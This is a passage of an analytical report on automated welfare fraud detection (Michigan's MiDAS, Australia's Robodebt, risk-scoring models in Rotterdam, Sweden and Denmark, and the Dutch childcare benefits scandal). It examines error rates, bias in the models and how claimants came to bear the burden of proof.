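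People still worked in these later stages, but their jobs did not include checking the accusation, so a mistake at the start could pass through several offices undetected. The head of the overpayment collection unit testified that her unit had no say in whether a debt was correct and that she had no power to stop collection. When claimants phoned to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call another number. Staff in the bankruptcy unit prepared files for the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to keep the debt alive after bankruptcy. These staff had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

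According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016. The fund includes penalties from both correct and false findings, and the source does not separate them.

### How often was MiDAS wrong?

The widely quoted 93 per cent error rate came from the first state review, which did not use a random sample. Associated Press (2017) described it as the rate for auto-adjudicated cases, and the agency left cases with some staff involvement for later. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the US Department of Labor had provided oversight and that the agency was refunding US$5.4 million to 2,571 people.

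The second set of figures, which covers all the cases in which claimants had not appealed, comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The total number of reversals comes from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, a report by SBAM, a small business association.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Reversed | Share |
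|---|---|---|---|
| First review, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Full review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,000 | 85% |
| Full review, flagged by computer and passed to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the remaining computer-only cases had a reversal rate of only about 74 per cent. Perhaps the agency started with the weakest findings, or its staff became stricter over time. The 85 per cent rate is still the better figure for the automatic findings, because it covers all those that nobody had appealed.

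In February 2016 Michigan's Auditor General reported that judges had affirmed only 8 per cent of the fraud findings appealed to them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92 per cent include findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so not all were overturned. People with a strong defence are also more likely to appeal, so the 8 per cent figure may not be representative of all fraud findings.

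The agency said that in most of the cases it reversed, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so the software's finding of intent, which carried the penalty, was wrong. In others, the claimant had not earned the reported quarterly wages in the weeks of the claim.

The agency published more detailed reasons for the cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the breakdown:

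- In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter.
- In 15 per cent, it had since obtained new information from the claimant.
- In 7.5 per cent, information had arrived after the original decision and the agency had not considered it.
- In 5 per cent, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In 0.5 per cent, a judge had returned the case for reconsideration.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging. Michigan's unemployment agency then reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could not prove it.

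The two explanations suggest that MiDAS produced false findings in two different ways. Averaging accounts for most of the reversals among the cases that staff had handled. There were more than three times as many reversals among the computer-only cases, so the agency's general statement about missing intent must mostly describe those. If so, the well-known error rate came more from how the software inferred intent than from how it divided wages. This is an inference, because the agency has not published separate reasons for the computer-only cases.

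### What a person had checked

Both systems produced false debts by applying simple rules, although the data import fault in MiDAS also caused errors. In 2014, claimants were showing judges documents that they had sent to the agency and that MiDAS should have contained. Government Technology reported that in July of that year Judge Nancy Bondar dismissed a fraud allegation and blamed the system for the notice. But the agency's published reasons for reversal do not include lost records, and the main reason it gives is the averaging rule. Even with perfect data, Michigan's formula would have recorded work in weeks when claimants had not worked, and its questionnaire would have treated a failure to respond as fraud.

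Australia's automated system removed the step in which an officer made enquiries. If an officer had asked the employer in the example for the dates of employment, they would have learned that the woman started work in January, and her case would have ended. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency stop automatically expiring the markers on vulnerable people's files, and that staff speak to a person before removing their marker. These markers matter most in a system that turns a missing reply into a debt, because they identify people who may be unable to reply.

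In Michigan, a report by the state's technology department described MiDAS as designed to work without human intervention. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the state's unemployment agency that an automated system could not make a fraud determination, which required a complete investigation and a chance for the claimant to answer the allegations first. The agency's director replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. She had already switched off the automatic findings in August, after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often.

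The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that human involvement reduces errors, but cases were not assigned to investigators at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the investigators' cases also involved contact with the claimant, so the agency had more evidence to work with. A 44 per cent reversal rate is also still very bad. The investigators seem to have accepted the quarterly averages, since these explain most of the reversals in their cases. Even after staff had taken over all the fraud decisions, judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions of every kind in the year to September 2016, partly because hearings brought out new facts.

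It is therefore useful to compare the output with evidence about the particular week or fortnight, which a person is well placed to obtain but may not seek. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) cites Green's survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the oversight often gave people no meaningful control, and that reviewers could lend legitimacy to the output instead of correcting it.

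Dedyaev also explains that a bad rule does more damage in software than in an office because a frontline official can relax it for someone whose circumstances do not fit, while software applies it to everyone until somebody redesigns the system. *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* describes an insurer that automated its claims. Simple claims went through faster, but the system could not handle complicated ones, and managers had cut human oversight so far that clerks found it hard to check their own work. Customer satisfaction and profits fell. Unlike an insurer's customers, unemployed people in Michigan could not switch to another provider.

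Australia has no error rate comparable to Michigan's because its government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging without first checking which ones were correct. Michigan reviewed its cases individually, and in December 2016 its legislature approved a bill requiring a state employee to verify each fraud finding. This requirement would not protect a claimant if the employee verified only that the software had divided the quarterly wages correctly.

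## How did risk scores choose people in Rotterdam, Sweden, Denmark and the Dutch tax office?

Robodebt and MiDAS turned mismatches between records directly into debts or fraud findings. A risk-scoring system instead ranks benefit recipients by their predicted chance of fraud or error, and officials investigate people near the top of the list. A high score alone can lead to wrongful selection but not a debt, and an innocent person is falsely accused only if the investigation also goes wrong.

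### From old case files to a ranked list

Rotterdam's model, which the city built with the consulting firm Accenture, is the best documented of the four because the city gave journalists the model itself. Lighthouse Reports dates its use from 2017, and the city dates it from 2018. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), the city chose the approach in 2017 and ran the algorithm from 2018 to 2021, which would explain the difference.

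Rotterdam based its risk scores on data about people whom officials had already investigated. There were 12,707 such investigations, according to a copy of WIRED's story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website. The city labelled each one "fraud" or "no fraud", and the fraud label covered any breach of the rules, including honest mistakes. It also had 315 variables about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' own judgements, some of them about physical appearance.

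Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that the city used these files to train a gradient boosting machine, a model that combines many small decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions, such as whether the person is a woman, to sort people into groups, and gives each group a number. The program builds one tree, measures where its predictions differ from the labels, and builds the next tree to reduce those errors. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, with up to nine questions each. A person's risk score is the sum of their numbers from all the trees, rescaled to fall between 0 and 1.

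The city then ranked its current recipients, about 30,000 people, by risk score. Lighthouse Reports gives the cut-off as the top 10 per cent, but also says that the city investigated about 1,000 people a year on this basis, which is closer to 3 per cent. An annual quota may explain the difference. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city government's review of the privacy risks of a planned successor to the model, describes how the city agrees on a number of re-examinations with the council each year and invites the people with the highest scores until it reaches that number. Ten per cent may only have been the threshold for testing the model.

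Some people on the list only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others received home visits, in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes, presumably to find out how many people lived there. Even a document check could interrupt someone's benefits. One woman told WIRED that she brought the wrong bank statements to her interview and refused to log in to her account in front of the officials, who suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later.

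### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 30,000 welfare recipients and 1,500 of them, or 5 per cent, commit fraud. Its model flags 3,000 people, including 900 of the 1,500 who commit fraud.

| | Commit fraud | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 26,400 | 27,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 28,500 | 30,000 |

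Seven in ten of the people flagged are innocent, even though the model is good. It finds 60 per cent of the fraud, about 900 cases, by checking 3,000 people, or 10 per cent of recipients. Checking the same number at random would find about 150 cases. Most of the people flagged are still innocent because innocent recipients outnumber fraudsters 19 to 1. The model flags only 7.4 per cent of innocent recipients, but that is more people than the total number of fraudsters.

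A high accuracy figure can hide this. The model classifies 27,300 of the 30,000 recipients correctly, or 91 per cent, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 95 per cent correctly.

The 2,100 innocent people on the list were wrongly selected, and how many of them are also falsely accused depends on the investigators. If investigators wrongly find against one in twenty of them, the city makes 105 false accusations. If the city treated every flag as proof without investigating, it would make 2,100.

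The best argument for risk scoring is that it troubles fewer innocent people, in this example 2,100 instead of the about 2,850 that a random check of the same size would. Gemeente Rotterdam gives this as one of the model's aims, along with saving staff time and finding mistakes before a large debt builds up. But a model tends to choose people with the same characteristics, perhaps year after year, instead of spreading the burden over everyone as random checks do.

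The argument also depends on the model's accuracy, and Rotterdam's model was much less accurate than the invented one. When the city checked people at random, it found a breach in about 21 per cent of cases. An internal evaluation found the model to be only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that means its checks found breaches 50 per cent more often, about 31 of every 100 people it chose had broken a rule and 69 had not. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who examined the city's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing".

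The city judged the model more favourably, reporting that from 2018 to 2021, checks based on it led to ended benefits and repayment claims more often than random or themed checks did. Both views are compatible with a model slightly better than chance. Like the Danish hit rates, the city's measure is weak because it counts wrongful repayment claims as successes.

### How past suspicion gets into the model

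Rotterdam trained its risk model on 12,707 past investigations that were not representative of its welfare recipients. The city had chosen some people at random, others because of anonymous tips, and others through themed investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, more than twice the share in the random checks.

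Checking more people in one neighbourhood than in another does little harm by itself if they are chosen at random and the data include those who had done nothing wrong. Suppose that two neighbourhoods, East and West, each have 1,000 recipients, and that 10 per cent in each have broken a rule. Officials check 500 people at random in East and 100 in West, and find 50 cases and 10 cases. A program given only those cases would find five times as many in East. Rotterdam's data also included the people who had done nothing wrong, so its program would find the same 10 per cent rate in both places.

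Now suppose that officials check 100 people at random in West and find 10 cases, but follow up 100 tips in East and find 40. The recorded rate is 40 per cent in East and 10 per cent in West. The model will rank people in East higher, although people in West break the rules just as often. Lighthouse Reports gives a similar example in which tips are more reliable than themed investigations and concern women more often than men. The same can happen if caseworkers distrust a group and check its papers more carefully, since they will find more small mistakes.

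The training data also had too few young people. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Age was still by far the most important variable in the model, and younger people received higher scores, even though the model was extrapolating from very little data for the youngest recipients.

Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included the results of investigations prompted by earlier versions. If one version sent investigators mainly to young mothers, the next would learn from many young mothers and few older men. Akhtar, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), in *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler*, a report for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, recommended that authorities retrain such models periodically or give less weight to old data. Either step helps when people's circumstances change, but neither removes the bias if the new data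 come from people the old model chose.

Rotterdam decided to train the planned successor to its risk model only on people it had invited at random. It also intended to exclude any variable with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic such as gender or origin, and to look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. Variables that each correlate only weakly with origin can still identify it in combination, so the city added a check on the final list. If 40 per cent of recipients were women, for example, 40 per cent of the people selected should be women.

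Random selection solves the problem of East and West, but investigators can still judge people differently once they have invited them. The municipality of Rotterdam also claimed that the new model would by definition be more effective than random selection, because it would learn from random checks. That does not follow, since a model can learn from good data and still find no pattern that predicts anything.

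### Whom Rotterdam's model ranked highest

Rotterdam's internal auditors reported on the algorithm in February 2021, and the city's Court of Auditors (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) followed in April. Both called for more openness about the model and a clear account of how the city prevented bias, according to Gemeente Rotterdam. The Court's report, *Gekleurde technologie*, found that the city had not properly organised responsibility for the algorithm and that outsiders could not trace how the city had settled ethical questions. It also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and judged that the city had taken too few precautions against biased results. The city accepted all six recommendations. A later audit, which the city council requested, was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

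The auditors identified a risk of bias but did not measure it. Lighthouse Reports (2023) and WIRED had the model, so they could test it for bias, and on 6 March 2023 they published results concluding that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

The journalists used two kinds of test, and counted people as high-risk if they scored in the top tenth of the training data. One test compared real groups, such as parents and people without children. This shows whom the model flags more often, but the cause could be something else that parents have in common. The other test isolated a single characteristic by scoring two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other.

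With everything else equal, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to count as high-risk as people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with the young scoring highest. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but changing the data to make everyone the parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference between parents and others therefore came from related characteristics, such as having been in a relationship.

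These effects added up. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent counted as high-risk, over five times the share when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

The journalists found no variable for ethnicity itself, so the conclusion about ethnicity depends on language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin. However, selection by language does not affect all minorities in the same way, and people the city had recorded as Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group. The gender result is less certain than the language result. In a second, artificial dataset that the journalists made as a check, men were slightly more likely than women to count as high-risk until the journalists held the other characteristics equal.

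Rotterdam did not release the labels showing who had broken a rule, so the journalists could establish that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not whether those groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. This matters because the highest Dutch court for social security cases has allowed cities to concentrate checks on groups where a breach is more likely, as long as the outcome does not discriminate.

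Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It also conceded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, although it pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. The model's code included a script for checking whether groups were over-represented in the top tenth of risk scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

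Removing suspicious variables from a risk model is difficult because other variables can reveal the same information. According to Van Schie and colleagues, the variables Rotterdam removed in 2021 included gender, language skills, and physical and psychological problems that kept people from working. Age, number of children, length of the current relationship and age at first childbirth stayed. Age at first childbirth is a mother's age minus that of her oldest child, so a model without a gender variable could still identify mothers.

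They also object that almost none of the variables describe what people did. The model had no variables for how much benefit a person had received or whether they met the conditions for it. Several variables recorded legitimate reasons for not working, such as a medical exemption from applying for jobs. The model could still be accurate, because a variable can help predict fraud without causing it. But recipients cannot change their age the way they can correct a wrong income figure.

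### Sweden: results as well as scores

The Swedish analysis could go further than the Rotterdam one because its data included the results of investigations. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency has used machine learning to score benefit applicants since at least 2013. The Inspectorate for Social Security, which supervises the agency, obtained data on applicants for the benefit paid to parents caring for a sick child, and concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally. Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the same dataset, which covered more than 6,000 people whom the algorithm had flagged in 2017.

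The journalists ran six fairness tests with advice from eight academics. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) names three of them. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the model flags. Predictive parity compares the share of flagged people in each group who had broken the rules. The false positive rate is the share of a group's innocent members whom the model flags.

The model too often selected women, people with a foreign background (those who were born abroad or whose parents were), people on low incomes and people without a university degree. Innocent people in these groups were also more likely to come under suspicion than other innocent people. Amnesty International, which reviewed the method, campaigns against the system, so its support is not independent confirmation. However, the inspectorate had reached a similar conclusion six years earlier.

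A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The 30,000 recipients in the earlier example could be split into two groups of 15,000, with 1,000 of the fraudsters in group A and 500 in group B. If the model flags 2,000 people in A, including 600 fraudsters, and 1,000 people in B, including 300 fraudsters, it passes predictive parity, since 30 per cent of the flagged people in each group committed fraud. But it also flags 1,400 of the 14,000 innocent people in A, or 10 per cent, and 700 of the 14,500 in B, or about 5 per cent. An honest person in group A is about twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, because other people in group A committed fraud more often.

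An agency would need to know how common fraud is in each group before it could use this arithmetic to argue that unequal false positive rates merely reflect unequal rates of fraud. The Swedish agency counted mistakes in its fraud estimates without checking whether they were intentional. It also would not say whether it had trained its algorithms on random samples.

In its reply to the inspectorate, the agency called the analysis flawed and its basis dubious. Anders Viseth, who oversees the fraud algorithm, denied any wrongdoing when journalists presented their findings. He argued that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision. His argument covers false accusations but leaves out the parents who go without money while they wait.

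The Swedish score also affected what kind of investigation a person received. The agency's ordinary caseworkers start by assuming that a claimant may have made a mistake. The people with the highest scores went automatically to the agency's control department, which handles suspected crime and can search social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. In Rotterdam, according to the city, the official who carried out a re-examination did not know whether the model or a random draw had selected the person. This is a useful safeguard because an investigator who knows that someone has a high risk score may read an ordinary mistake as deceit.

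The Swedish results cover 2017, and the agency may have changed its model since then. Secrecy around the system makes this hard for outsiders to check.

### Denmark: evidence from the design

Denmark's fraud models belong to Udbetaling Danmark's Joint Data Unit. The authority can use nine state databases, including tax, property and employment records, according to IAPP's *Denmark's welfare auditing system under scrutiny by privacy advocates* (2023). Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) also lists data on citizenship, place of birth, changes of address, family relationships, health and education. The models use these data to produce a "question list" of people with a supposedly higher risk of fraud or error. In 2019 the authority was reportedly using about 60 models.

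*How We Did It*, an article by Amnesty's researchers for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes a Danish model called "Really Single". It is meant to predict whether a person lives alone, because some Danish pensions and child benefits include extra money for single people. Its inputs include a housing score and a score for atypical residents, and both appear to weigh heavily in the result. The model is more likely to select people with more than two children, households with several generations, and older people who live with others. A grandmother who lives with her daughter's family has an unusual household by Danish standards, but that is not evidence that she has a partner.

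"Model Abroad" is used to find people who may have moved away without telling the authority. It estimates the strength of a person's ties to each country from information such as periods of residence abroad, border crossings, and property or vehicles in another country. The authority uses the result to prioritise people for investigation if they have medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Because the score is relative to other claimants, someone will always have the strongest ties, even in a year when nobody has moved away.

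Amnesty's researchers worked from redacted design documents for some of the models, a presentation by the project team and 34 interviews. These sources show what information goes into a model and sometimes how much weight it has, but not whom the models flagged or how often an investigation found nothing. To find that out, the researchers would have needed the code, the data and the results for different groups, and the authority turned down their requests. It said that it had no demographic data on the people its models classified, and that it continually overwrites the information on high-risk cases. If so, the authority lacks the feedback that Rotterdam's unused script would have provided, and cannot itself check whether its models choose some groups too often.

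Amnesty's two main criticisms therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. It argues that Model Abroad discriminates directly because its design explicitly uses foreign ties, and this legal argument does not depend on the model's results. It also predicts that Really Single puts migrants, disabled people and older people at a disadvantage, which the model's results could confirm or refute.

The Danish authority Udbetaling Danmark defended its controls, saying they have a clear purpose, are proportionate, comply with Danish and EU law, and help it pay people the correct benefit. It also rejected Amnesty's argument that the models amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits. Amnesty answered that the authority had provided no detailed evidence or independent assessment to support this.

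According to the authority's own figures for 2018, caseworkers took up little more than half of the cases, which suggests that they did not simply follow the computer, but most of their investigations led to no change. These figures cover the authority's data matching in general, so they do not measure the error rate of any one model.

Akhtar and colleagues argue that profiling affects people's rights as soon as an authority uses it to decide whether to open a case. They also warn that a model meant to support a decision can end up controlling it. The Danish screening figures are some evidence that this did not happen when cases were opened, but they don't show which groups' cases the caseworkers kept.

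### The Dutch tax office: nationality as an input

The evidence on the Dutch tax office's risk classification model is thinner. The office used this machine-learning model as one of several ways to choose which parents to investigate in the childcare benefits scandal, and abandoned it after the scandal became public. Lighthouse Reports says that the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Dutch press criticised the model for using variables such as income and whether a claimant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International concluded in a 2021 report that racial profiling was part of the system's design.

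The tax office's model used nationality itself, so its critics did not have to argue, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, that language stood in for origin. Being Dutch has no bearing on whether a parent used childcare or paid their share of the cost. The model could still have found a statistical link if officials had previously focused on foreign parents, just as tips made East look worse than West. The 2013 Bulgarian affair had given officials a political reason to do so, but this explanation has not been established.

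It is unclear how many parents the model harmed, and Lighthouse Reports considers the extent of its role in the scandal uncertain. The anti-fraud team did not need risk scores for its group investigations, and the tax office also kept a separate register of suspected fraud that recorded nationality. The criticism of the model is good evidence that the office selected some parents in a discriminatory way, but it does not show what share of the roughly 26,000 false accusations began with a high score.

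Being selected was especially dangerous for these parents because, under the strict recovery rules, an official reviewing an honest parent's file could easily find a reason to reclaim the whole allowance.

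## How did people come to have to prove their innocence?

Someone who applies for a benefit normally has to show that they qualify, but an agency that wants money back normally has to show that the payment was wrong. Recipients have duties throughout, such as reporting their wages, but failing to answer a letter does not by itself mean that someone owes money.

The agencies shifted the burden of proof in different ways. In Australia and Michigan, they treated silence and missing papers as evidence against claimants. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed whole allowances over single mistakes and gave some parents a label that barred them from payment plans. In Sweden, parents went without money while investigators were still checking their claims.

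### Silence as evidence

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a past payment is a debt "if, and only if" the Act makes it one, which it does when the person was not entitled to the money. Entitlement for a fortnight depends on income in that fortnight. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), Victoria Legal Aid's argument for Deanna Amato in her test case, also relies on a 1982 judgment about an older family payment. The judges held that the government could recover an overpayment only after an official had determined that the conditions for recovery existed.

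The submissions, which rely largely on facts both sides had agreed, describe how the department worked between February 2017 and late 2018. The department wrote to the person's last known address and allowed 28 days for a reply. A compliance officer then had to decide, using "suitable information", whether there was a debt. The instructions let the officer use the averaged tax figure, but not the income the person had reported at the time unless the department had already verified it. The officer telephoned twice and, if nobody answered or the person had no documents, applied the average. So a human took part in these decisions, but the instructions usually excluded the only information on file about the fortnights in question.

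A mismatch with the tax record can mean that somebody hid their wages, so the department had some reason to distrust people's own reports. That was a reason to ask the employer, but it did not make the average any more accurate.

To avoid having their income averaged, people had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to approach a former boss because they would have to reveal that they had been on benefits.

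Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, examined complaints about the scheme as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against federal agencies. Centrelink is the department's benefit service. Five of his cases show how an honest person could fail to answer properly:

| Complainant | What went wrong | First demand | After review |
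|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | Could not get payslips because the business had changed owners several times | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Mr S, a casual security guard | Confirmed his annual income online without realising that the system would average it | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | Letters went to an online account she had set up only for health insurance | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | Had her payslips but could not work out how to enter fortnightly earnings | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
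| Ms B | Letters went to her parents' address while she was abroad | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

People who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, so these reductions do not show how large the typical error was. The department could not have known either, because it had not modelled how many debts averaging would overstate or understate. Ms H asked whether staff could contact her former employer, and they told her that this was her responsibility, although the department had the legal power to demand the employer's records and she did not.

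Glenn lists the decision to stop using this power among the main sources of the scheme's efficiency. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. Someone still had to find out what people had earned each fortnight, and the department saved money by leaving that work to the recipients.

Amato's case shows what could happen to someone who never learned that the department wanted an answer. She received A$2,882.20 in Austudy, a student payment, between April and June 2012. In March 2018 the department demanded A$3,215.38, including a penalty of A$291.10. Even without the penalty, this was more than she had received, because officials had included a fortnight for which they had not paid her.

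The department sent its letters to an address she had left about three years earlier. One came back marked "return to sender", but the department kept writing there. Officers also phoned three times and left two messages, neither of which mentioned a debt, according to the call records. In September 2018 the department took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She found out in January 2019.

The department asked her employer and bank for records only after she sued. The records showed that she owed A$1.48 for one fortnight and that the department had underpaid her by A$485.16 overall. The department waived the A$1.48 and returned the refund, but its letter did not mention the underpayment.

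The 10 per cent penalty had its own legal test. It applied to people who had failed to provide information required by law, or who had knowingly or recklessly given false information. The department's letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but the Royal Commission found that they were not presented as formal notices under the law. Ignoring one was therefore not the same as refusing a legal demand. Later internal advice seems to have treated a debt produced by averaging as proof that the person had failed to report income.

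In Michigan, not replying to a questionnaire could itself count as proof of fraud, so a claimant who had missed it could contest the accusation only by appealing.

### Why Robodebt's debts were unlawful

The legal argument against Robodebt has four steps:

1. The department may demand repayment only of a debt that exists under the Social Security Act.
2. An income-related debt exists only if the person received more than they were entitled to in a particular fortnight.
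3. An average over a year is not evidence of what the person earned in that fortnight.
4. An official who relies only on the average therefore has no evidence of a debt, and the demand is invalid.

Amato's lawyers supported this by pointing to the rest of the Act. It gave the department ample power to obtain accurate income figures, so the department had no need to guess. It also allowed officials to spread income over longer periods in certain defined circumstances. The lawyers argued that Parliament had therefore considered when averaging was acceptable and had not included this case.

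In Amato's case, the government conceded that the key elements of the process were unlawful, Victoria Legal Aid reported. In its order, quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the court called the conclusion that a debt had arisen "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", meaning that the evidence could not logically support it.

The most reasonable defence of the scheme is in Glenn's report, published more than two years before the concession. He accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had when it made each decision, and that it could decide again if better information arrived. Agencies do have to act on incomplete records, or someone could avoid a debt for ever by not replying. But the department's information was incomplete largely by choice, because it set aside the person's own fortnightly reports and could have asked the employer.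 Glenn himself suggested that the department reconsider who should bear the risk of debts calculated on incomplete information.

Murphy's declarations of illegality in the later class action, made with the Commonwealth's consent, cover debts that it had based solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant amount. An average might still be good evidence if an official also had the person's employment contract showing a fixed salary.

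The declarations also leave out people whose debts were not based on averaging. Some of them might have argued that their debts were "tainted" because they had sent in their payslips only in response to a Robodebt letter. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail at trial.

Because the Commonwealth gave way in both cases, neither judge had to decide the question against a full defence. However, it had also promised to refund what it had collected, which suggests its lawyers did not have a good answer.

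### Losing everything over one mistake

The Dutch childcare allowance covers between a third and 96 per cent of the cost of childcare, depending on income, and parents pay the rest. The 2005 act on means-tested benefits had no hardship clause, which would have let officials make an exception when a rule produced an unreasonable result. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who failed to meet one condition could lose the whole allowance, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, at first agreed with this reading.

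Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the allowance covers 90 per cent. The mother should pay €1,000 herself but pays only €800. One proportionate solution would base the allowance on the €9,800 the childminder actually received. She would then be entitled to €8,820 instead of €9,000 and would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she had to repay €9,000.

About 8,000 parents suffered from strict rules of this kind, under which a missing signature or an unreported change in income could be enough to trigger a demand for a large repayment. Many of them really had made a mistake, so the authority had proved a fault, but only a small one. Evidence that the child had attended every day, or that the mother had paid most of her share, made no difference to the amount demanded.

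Parents could also lose the allowance through someone else's dishonesty. In November 2010 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies rather than from parents who had acted in good faith. The social affairs minister, Henk Kamp, replied that this was legally impossible and that the parents should take the agency to court. A family facing a demand for thousands of euros would also have had to fund a lawsuit, with no guarantee that the agency could pay.

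It's debatable whether the fault lay in the law or in the way officials read it. Parliament had passed an act without a hardship clause, and the Council of State's early rulings gave the tax authority good reason to think it had no choice but to demand full repayment. The court later changed its position and held that the authority could consider whether recovery was proportionate in each case. A 2019 draft opinion by the government's own lawyer supported the same view, although it also called full repayment justifiable. The strict reading was therefore defensible, but officials could have chosen a milder one.

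### Presuming fraud and intent

The anti-fraud team that the tax authority created in 2013 assumed that about 80 per cent of the people it dealt with were fraudsters. The tax authority had no figures to support this. The team pursued all of a childcare agency's clients together, so parents came under suspicion because of the agency they had used.

In the best-known case, a judge found no fraud at an agency in Eindhoven in 2012. The tax authority still treated it as a suspected site of fraud in October 2013. Visits to sixteen of its childminders the next month produced no evidence of fraud, but in April 2014 officials classified 317 of its clients as fraudsters, almost all of them people with dual citizenship. Even if the 80 per cent assumption had been right, about 63 of the 317 would have been innocent, and officials had no way to tell which ones.

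The team also investigated 630 other agencies, and an estimated 2,200 families suffered from its methods. Officials recommended only 200 of the people they had labelled fraudsters for prosecution over forged documents, and the prosecutions ended in 15 convictions and 8 settlements. Criminal courts need stronger evidence than tax officials do, so the other parents were not necessarily all innocent. But these results do not fit the idea that four in five were guilty.

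The authority could also record that a debt was due to "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred parents from the standard repayment arrangement. Under that arrangement, parents paid what they could for two years without falling below subsistence level, and the authority then treated the remainder as irrecoverable. If the mother in the example could spare €75 a month, she would normally pay €1,800 over two years and be free of the remaining €7,200. With the label, she would need ten years at the same rate to pay off the full €9,000.

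An internal memorandum from 2016 recommended automatically giving the label to anyone with a childcare debt above €3,000. Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior finance minister who released it in 2020, said it was unclear whether officials had carried out the recommendation. If they did, the all-or-nothing rule would have made many parents look dishonest. The mother's €180 shortfall is far below the threshold, but the €9,000 the authority would demand is well above it. The size of the demand depended mostly on how the authority read the law, so it was weak evidence of what she intended. An innocent parent would also have found it hard to remove the label, because no document proves a lack of intent.

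### Waiting without money

Lighthouse Reports found that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency delayed or suspended benefits during investigations, before anyone had decided that there was a debt or fraud. Some parents could not cover basic essentials as a result. The reporting does not describe the legal power the agency used, so it does not show that withholding the money was unlawful.

Swedish investigators can obtain records from schools and banks themselves, and a parent does not have to disprove a debt. But the parent goes without the money while the agency checks the claim. For example, a mother who stays at home for a week with a sick child loses that week's wages. If the agency takes two months to check her claim and then pays in full, its final decision is correct and its records contain no mistake, but she may have missed a rent payment.

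There are good reasons to check claims before paying them. The Bulgarian fraud was possible because the Dutch tax authority paid allowances immediately and checked them later. A short delay also prevents overpayments that an agency would later have to reclaim. Whether a delay is fair depends on how long it lasts, how strong the suspicion is and whether the person has anything else to live on. A high risk score is weak grounds for leaving a family without income, since many people with high scores are innocent.

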